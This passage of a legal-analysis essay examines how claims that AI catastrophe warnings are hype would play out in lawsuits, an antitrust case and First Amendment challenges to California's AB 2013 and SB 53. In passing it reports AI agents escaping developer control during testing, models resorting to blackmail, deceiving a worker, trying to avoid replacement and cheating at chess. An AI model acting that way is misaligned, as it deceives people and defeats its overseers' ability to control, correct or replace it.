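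Altman's quip about the end of the world is vague enough to count as puffery. Amodei's 25 percent figure is too specific for that, but Anthropic could call it an opinion. However, both defenses mainly work against claims that a statement deceived someone, and the nonprofits say these statements are true. Calling the statements puffery could persuade a judge to give them less weight, but it wouldn't end the case.

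It could also start other cases. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a company's share-offering documents isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but can be one if the company never believed it. Anthropic could therefore safely tell a court that it had been too pessimistic. Saying it hadn't meant its warnings would be much riskier so soon after a record share sale and while the Federal Trade Commission is looking into possible deception.

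Even then, shareholders would have trouble suing over exaggerated danger. A warning that overstates a risk should lower the share price, so buyers would have paid too little. To have a complaint, they would first have to prove the investment version of the hype charge, that the warnings made the technology seem more powerful and the shares more valuable. Customers who paid for early access to a supposedly dangerous model might have a simpler claim.

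If the company stood by the warnings, the nonprofits would ask how it can lawfully build something that its own chief executive gives a one-in-four chance of going very badly.

A company would more likely say that the danger is real but that the company is handling it responsibly. Amodei's estimate was about the future of AI in general, and Anthropic has always argued that careful companies should be the ones to build it. This position is consistent with most of what the executives have said. But it depends on assurances about safety, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, attacks such assurances in a separate suit against OpenAI.

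In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta says that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He uses those warnings to argue that the company knew the risk, and calls its repeated assurances about safeguards misleading. He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That admission is much better evidence than a forecast of extinction, because it is about past events that OpenAI is best placed to count.

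Bonta makes a version of the hype charge too. He writes that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the Hugging Face attack helped to evoke "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Critics of hype usually complain that frightening talk sells the product, but Bonta argues that it can also excuse the company, because an agent that "goes rogue" sounds like something nobody could have prevented.

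He treats the danger as real and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The two parts of his argument are consistent, since a company can be responsible for a real danger and also describe it in a way that makes the company look less responsible.

OpenAI's pause in training could also hurt it. California courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a precaution taken after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, because that would discourage precautions. But the nonprofits might cite the pause to rebut any claim that a halt is impractical.

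The developers can probably put off choosing among these positions. In a California court, a defendant can begin with a demurrer, an argument that the plaintiffs have no legal claim even if all the facts they allege are true. The developers could argue that no law forbids building AGI, that the nonprofits haven't suffered the kind of injury required to sue, and that legislators should make decisions about a whole industry. If a judge agreed, the case would end without anyone having to say under oath whether the warnings were sincere.

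### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing their progress so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers.

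According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of what customers pay for. Competition normally forces each company to improve its models quickly. If the main rivals all agree to slow down, subscribers pay the same price for a product that improves less. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged deal as public.

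In the reported allegations, the subscribers don't accuse the executives of inventing the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if its safety depends on "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. He is suspicious about who would control the slowdown and who would benefit from it. The subscribers also say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

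That concession is sensible because the law would probably protect such requests anyway. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking companies they competed with, and had disguised their role in it. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't forbid companies to seek favorable legislation together, even if they wanted to destroy their competitors. The regulatory capture that Sacks accuses Anthropic of would therefore usually be legal under antitrust law, even if he were right about the company's motives.

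A private agreement among AI companies to slow down doesn't have the same protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. If AI companies agreed to slow down, proving that they sincerely feared extinction wouldn't be enough to defend the agreement. They would do better to argue that they were setting a common safety standard that made their products more valuable.

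The subscribers' harder task is proving there was a deal. Courts don't infer an agreement just because competitors act alike, and four executives who publicly endorse an idea haven't necessarily promised one another anything. Altman's reply helps both sides. He welcomed a "federal framework" for safety, which is lobbying. But he also wrote that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work, which the subscribers can present as acceptance of Amodei's offer.

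Amodei anticipated this problem in the essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated discussions between the companies "or at least enable[d]" them, and that it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies that fix prices usually try to hide it, so a public request for permission is some evidence that he wanted a slowdown for the reasons he gave. It isn't strong evidence, because a company that is already ahead might also want government approval for an agreement that preserves each company's current position.

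The companies may have slowed down for reasons other than the essay. OpenAI's pause followed Florida's filing and a series of escapes by its own agents, and either would be a good reason to stop training even without any promise to Anthropic. If the nonprofits won their case in San Francisco, subscribers would have no antitrust claim over the slower progress, because a court would have ordered it.

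## The charge in constitutional challenges to AI safety laws

A developer that objects to an AI safety law can ask a court to strike it down, perhaps on the ground that legislators believed industry hype. The judge then decides whether the legislature had enough evidence to act, not whether Dario Amodei is a believable witness. Legislators, unlike jurors, may talk to lobbyists, read the newspapers and reach a decision before a hearing.

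An interested source therefore weakens the defense of a law less than it weakens a lawsuit that depends on one witness. If a judge ignores everything Anthropic told a committee, the state can still defend the law with the rest of its evidence. How much evidence the state needs depends on the test the court applies.

### Interested witnesses in the cable television case

The leading case on legislative evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997). In 1992 Congress ordered cable systems to carry local television stations. Congress predicted that cable companies would otherwise drop many stations, partly because they competed with them for advertising, and that those stations would then decline or fail. About 40 percent of households had no cable and relied on free broadcasts. Cable companies sued because the law limited their freedom to choose channels.

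When the case first reached the Supreme Court in 1994, the justices decided that the law didn't depend on what the stations broadcast, so it had to pass only intermediate scrutiny. But four of them thought Congress's prediction needed more support, and the Court sent the case back. The two sides spent another 18 months gathering evidence, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages.

In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions, especially about industries that are changing quickly. The justices had to decide only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and supported by "substantial evidence," not whether it was right. Kennedy admitted that there was some evidence against that conclusion, since the number of stations had kept growing while no such rule was in force.

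Much of the evidence in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* came from people with money at stake. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1997), dissenting, traced the testimony about cable companies' incentives to four witnesses, three speaking for broadcasters' associations and one for a consumer group. All of their organizations were by then defending the law in court. She thought judges should treat the testimony of interested people "with a degree of skepticism".

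She also tested the witnesses' claims. An expert for the law's own defenders said that advertising brought in 1 to 5 percent of revenue at most large cable systems. A cable company that dropped a popular station to capture its advertising would therefore risk losing subscribers, its main source of income, for very little gain. This objection is better than pointing out who employed the witnesses, because it would hold no matter who testified.

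Kennedy replied that it was in "the nature of the legislative process" to hear from the people a law would affect most, and that the cable companies had sent representatives to Congress too. That is a good answer when both sides can afford to expose each other's mistakes, as both sides of the AI dispute can. But his reply appears in a passage about cable companies' anticompetitive motives. Justice Stephen Breyer, who cast the fifth vote, didn't join the opinion where it relied on those motives, so probably only four justices endorsed the reply.

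Kennedy also cited the cable industry's internal studies, which the other side had obtained during the lawsuit and which showed how badly stations needed a place on cable. They were more convincing than a lobbyist's testimony because nobody had written them to persuade Congress. A long lawsuit over an AI law could likewise reveal developers' private risk assessments, which would be much better evidence of whether the warnings are hype than anything the companies have told legislators.

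### How the burden of proof rises and falls

Courts usually give states less benefit of the doubt when they restrict what businesses say to customers. Florida once barred accountants from calling or visiting potential business clients uninvited, on the theory that accountants desperate for work would bend the rules. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) because a state must show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it "to a material degree". Florida had no studies or anecdotes and relied on a statement by a former chairman of the board that regulated accountants. The Court rejected the statement because it offered conclusions without evidence, not because of the job he had held.

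Two years later Florida did better with evidence from an equally interested source. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, wanted to stop them from writing to accident victims for 30 days after an accident, and it gave the Court a 106-page summary of its own study of lawyers' advertising. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), O'Connor wrote the opinion accepting this evidence, and Kennedy dissented, complaining of "self-serving and unsupported" statements. In the 1997 cable decision, Kennedy wrote the opinion accepting interested evidence and O'Connor dissented. The laws were different, but the switch suggests that how much justices object to interested evidence depends partly on what they think of the law.

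A state has a lighter burden when it requires a business to disclose facts than when it stops the business from speaking. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline a lawyer for advertising that clients who lost would owe no legal fees without mentioning that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a required disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to the state's interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. A state doesn't need a survey to defend such a rule, though the Court said in 2018 that the harm must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical".

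The hype charge could do the most damage when courts decide whether a required disclosure is "uncontroversial". *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts have blocked mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require a notice about cell phone radiation because the notice didn't make shops take sides in a heated political dispute.

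If a state ordered developers to print a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, a developer could argue that respectable experts, such as Yann LeCun, dispute the danger. It wouldn't have to prove that the danger was hype. The test has no obvious way to discount dissent that an industry has paid for, so it could have helped the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel. In the glyphosate case, though, the dissenters included the federal Environmental Protection Agency, so the manufacturer hadn't paid for all of the dissent.

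Judges are now deciding which of these tests applies to AI companies. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, covering twelve topics such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to speak. AB 2013 isn't about catastrophic risk, but the safety laws also work by making companies publish information.

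On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they would help customers compare models. He was inclined to think they met the *Zauderer* standard, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, the intermediate scrutiny test for commercial speech, which was also used in *Edenfield*.

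xAI argued that the information had no clear value to consumers, and Bernal answered that this "strains credulity". He was relying on common sense, which was enough at an early stage. But he left open whether evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use, and he thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

### Regulatory capture as a legal argument

A developer challenging a safety law would probably lose even if it proved that Anthropic had backed the law to hurt its rivals and that some legislators had wanted to help. Courts seldom strike down a law over the motives of the people who passed it. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. Congress had made this a crime the year before, and some members had said openly that they wanted to punish protesters.

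In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the law anyway. It reasoned that one legislator's speech doesn't reveal why hundreds of others voted for a bill. Congress could also pass the same law again after a more careful speech, so striking it down would achieve little. Courts do consider motive in some cases, such as those about racial or religious discrimination. They also consider a law's official findings. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), Vermont's findings helped show that the state wanted to weaken drug companies' sales pitches to doctors, and the Court struck down the law.

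xAI tried an argument about motive against AB 2013. It said California wanted to root out data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", which would have made the law look like an attempt to control what models say. But Bernal pointed out that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, a union group that supported the bill, and not from any legislator or the law itself. LawAI noted that the law doesn't even require companies to report on bias. A developer that quoted Anthropic's letter supporting a safety law would probably get the same answer.

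Suing Anthropic for its lobbying wouldn't work either, because of the *Noerr* decision. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) involved a clear example of raising rivals' costs. Large coal companies and the miners' union had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to a federal power agency, which would make it harder for small mines to compete. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't forbid this lobbying either, extending *Noerr*'s protection to requests made to executive officials.

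The protection, known as the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, has an exception for "sham" petitions, as when a company floods an agency with baseless objections only to delay a competitor. Telling a committee that a danger is greater than it is probably wouldn't qualify. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court observed that some misrepresentations are tolerated in politics but not in court. But the doctrine protects lobbyists, not the laws they obtain, so a challenger can still argue that favoring one company isn't a proper purpose for a law.

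Federal appeals courts disagree about that argument, mostly in cases about coffin sales. Several states allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell coffins, and other sellers sued. These cases weren't about speech, so the courts applied rational basis review, which requires only that a law have a rational connection to some legitimate purpose.

| Case | Who sued | Is protecting favored businesses a legitimate purpose? |
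|---|---|---|
| *Craigmiles v. Giles* (Sixth Circuit, 2002) | Independent casket stores in Tennessee | No |
| *Powers v. Harris* (Tenth Circuit, 2004) | People selling caskets online in Oklahoma | Yes |
| *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (Ninth Circuit, 2008) | A California pest controller who didn't use pesticides | No, if it is the only purpose |
| *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (Fifth Circuit, 2013) | Louisiana monks who made caskets | No |

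In *Powers*, the Tenth Circuit called handing out economic favors to local industries the "favored pastime" of state and local governments. If courts struck down every law that helped somebody's business, few economic laws would survive. But the other courts found that the states' explanations made no sense. Louisiana, for example, said it was protecting consumers and public health, though it had no rules on how to build a casket and didn't require one for burial.

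California is in the Ninth Circuit, so a developer there could argue that a safety law exists only to protect Anthropic. But the developer would have to persuade a judge that preventing mass deaths isn't a plausible reason for the law. The argument would work best against a rule that did nothing for safety and that only Anthropic could easily obey. It is weaker against SB 53 because that law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and other companies of its size.

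### Facts that nobody cross-examined

Judges also learn about AI from amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court. In July 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and groups filed one supporting California in the xAI appeal. They cited much newer evidence than legislators had in 2024, including an April 2026 Stanford report that generative AI had reached 53 percent adoption within three years.

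Allison Orr Larsen, a professor at William & Mary Law School, criticized this practice in *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014). She found that Supreme Court justices regularly cite amicus briefs for facts that no witness has testified to and that the other side may have had little chance to answer. Some of the studies in these briefs came from the groups that filed them. In a 2011 case about background checks on NASA contract workers, the Court repeated a claim that more than 88 percent of American companies run such checks. The claim came from a brief by an association of companies that sell background checks, and Larsen couldn't find any source for it.

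Her criticism applies only partly to the xAI brief, because the groups name their sources and a judge can look them up. It applies better to their funding, which they don't disclose in the brief. They state in the first footnote that no party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and that only they, their members and their lawyers paid for it. Federal rules required that statement, but it doesn't show judges who funds the groups. In 2024 a federal rules committee proposed that groups filing such briefs also disclose whether a party had supplied a quarter or more of their revenue. A donor that wasn't a party, as Coefficient Giving or Anthropic would be here, could still go unnamed.

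The funding behind the cited studies is even harder to see. The groups cite Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, but their brief doesn't mention that Coefficient Giving funds Epoch. The funding is no reason to doubt the estimate, which other researchers can check. But a judge who wanted to treat the estimate as the Supreme Court treated research funded by Exxon in *Exxon v. Baker* would first have to find out about the funding.

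Another brief came from a group that includes the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). When Stuart Russell, a founder of the association, testified for Musk, OpenAI's lawyers could question him in front of the jury, but xAI's lawyers can answer the association's brief only in writing. If a disputed fact mattered to the outcome, the appeals court could send the case back for evidence, as the Supreme Court did in a case about cable television.

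### A challenge to SB 53

A large developer could sue California, claiming that SB 53 is based on hype. The law requires the developer to publish a safety plan and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments. The best guide to the material legislators had is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), including its footnotes.

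| Evidence | Who produced it | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Letter supporting the bill | Anthropic | The law would bind it and its rivals |
| Tests in which Claude turned to blackmail and GPT-4 deceived a worker | Anthropic and OpenAI | They sell the models |
| Tests in which models tried to avoid replacement or cheated at chess | Apollo Research and Palisade Research | Their work depends on concern about AI risk |
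| Statement on the risk of extinction | Center for AI Safety | It relies on donors, and some signers run AI companies |
| Classroom exercise in which chatbots helped students identify four potential pandemic pathogens | Researchers at MIT | One author co-founded a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Experiment in which a drug-design system produced 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours | Drug researchers, in a scientific journal | No evident stake in frontier AI |
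| *International AI Safety Report* | Nearly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio | Varies from author to author |
| Report of the governor's working group | A panel led by Fei-Fei Li and two others | Li also runs an AI startup |
| Letter asking for changes | Three business groups | They represent companies the law covers |

These interests don't all favor the same side. Li's startup has raised money from Andreessen Horowitz, which fights AI regulation, and she had publicly opposed the stricter SB 1047. The University of California supported SB 53, which plans a public computing center, preferably at the university. That gave the university a good reason to support the bill regardless of its views on extinction risk.

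If the judge excluded everything from AI companies, business groups and organizations that depend on concern about AI risk, the experiments on biological and chemical weapons and the two expert reports would remain. The expert reports aren't entirely independent, because they draw on tests by developers and safety groups. The experiments also have weaknesses. The MIT exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine. The drug researchers used a small, specialized system and only predicted by computer that the molecules would be toxic. Their experiment is better evidence that AI can help design poisons than that the largest models need special rules.

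The developer would also quote the committee's staff, who wrote that experts disagree about rogue AI partly because of a "small, albeit growing, body of evidence". But California doesn't have to prove that AI could end the human race, because SB 53 defines a catastrophe as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion in damage in 2017 without AI, so someone can think an AI-run cyberattack could do more than $1 billion in damage without believing in superintelligence.

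The business groups that opposed SB 53 also conceded part of the danger, complaining in a letter that the bill ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". This complaint supported their attack on an exemption for smaller companies, so the letter is less revealing than the cable industry's private studies. It would still embarrass any member that later told a court the danger was imaginary.

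SB 53's whistleblower protections mostly regulate how companies treat employees, so a court would probably apply rational basis review to them. Under that test, the Supreme Court has allowed laws based on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". The protections would therefore survive even if the judge disregarded the whole record.

The publishing requirements would probably also survive if a court applied *Zauderer*. SB 53 requires a developer to describe what it does about certain risks, not to say that AI is dangerous, and the developer may add that it thinks the risks are tiny. The remaining evidence should be enough to show that the harm is more than hypothetical.

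Excluding the interested sources would matter most under *Central Hudson*, because the state would have to show that the harms are real and that publishing safety plans would reduce them. It could probably show that the harms from weapons and cyberattacks are real, but much of its direct evidence about loss of control comes from developers and safety groups. If the court allowed new evidence, as in the cable case, California could add the 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't raise money from investors.

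California may find it harder to show that the law helps, and the hype charge has little bearing on that question. A developer could accept that AI might help someone kill thousands of people and still ask how publishing a document on a website would prevent it. California's best reply comes from the governor's working group, which pointed to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about smoking. If developers must publish what they know about their models, officials and outside experts can act on it. The burden is also small, since Anthropic told the committee that it and many other developers already did most of what the bill required.

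The developer would want strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. California lost under this test in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), over a law restricting the sale of violent video games to minors. The Supreme Court found that the state's psychological studies didn't prove that the games caused aggression, and wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. But the developer could argue that confidential reports to the state would protect people just as well as public ones, and that argument might win even if every source in the record were disinterested.

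There is a real chance that a court would apply strict scrutiny, as the developer wants. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a California law requiring online services to report the risks they pose to children. The judges objected that companies had to "opine on" those risks. SB 53 also requires risk assessments, so it is more open to this objection than AB 2013, which requires only facts about data. California could answer that the children's law concerned harmful content, and therefore what people may say online, while SB 53 concerns weapons, crimes and loss of control.

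### Lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have asked a court to strike down a law on catastrophic AI risk. California, New York and, most recently, Illinois have such laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). xAI did sue Colorado in April, but over its law on algorithmic discrimination, Tech Jack Solutions reported.

xAI's case against California is before the Ninth Circuit. Outside groups filed briefs in July, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why people who care about catastrophic risk are watching a dispute over training data. If the judges applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013, companies could use the decision to challenge all three states' safety laws. Even the *Central Hudson* test would give them a stronger basis to sue than *Zauderer*. A spokesperson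 for one of the groups supporting California thought xAI would probably lose but could do enormous damage if it won, and so compared the suit to an existential risk.

The people most willing to call warnings of AI catastrophe hype would often have trouble suing over SB 53. A plaintiff normally has to show that a law harms it, and Andreessen Horowitz and most of the startups it owns don't train models large enough for the law to cover. A trade association could sue for its larger members. But some of those members publish their own warnings about catastrophic risk, and complying may cost them less than a long lawsuit, since the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

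SB 53 covers SpaceXAI, which showed its willingness to sue when it challenged AB 2013 on December 29, 2025. But the next day the company published a frontier AI framework, the kind of document SB 53 requires, and the brief supporting California lists it. If SpaceXAI attacked SB 53 as hype, California would quote Musk's testimony that AI could kill everyone. The company would also need more than general complaints about the industry. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal faulted it in the AB 2013 case for resorting to "generalizations and hypotheticals".
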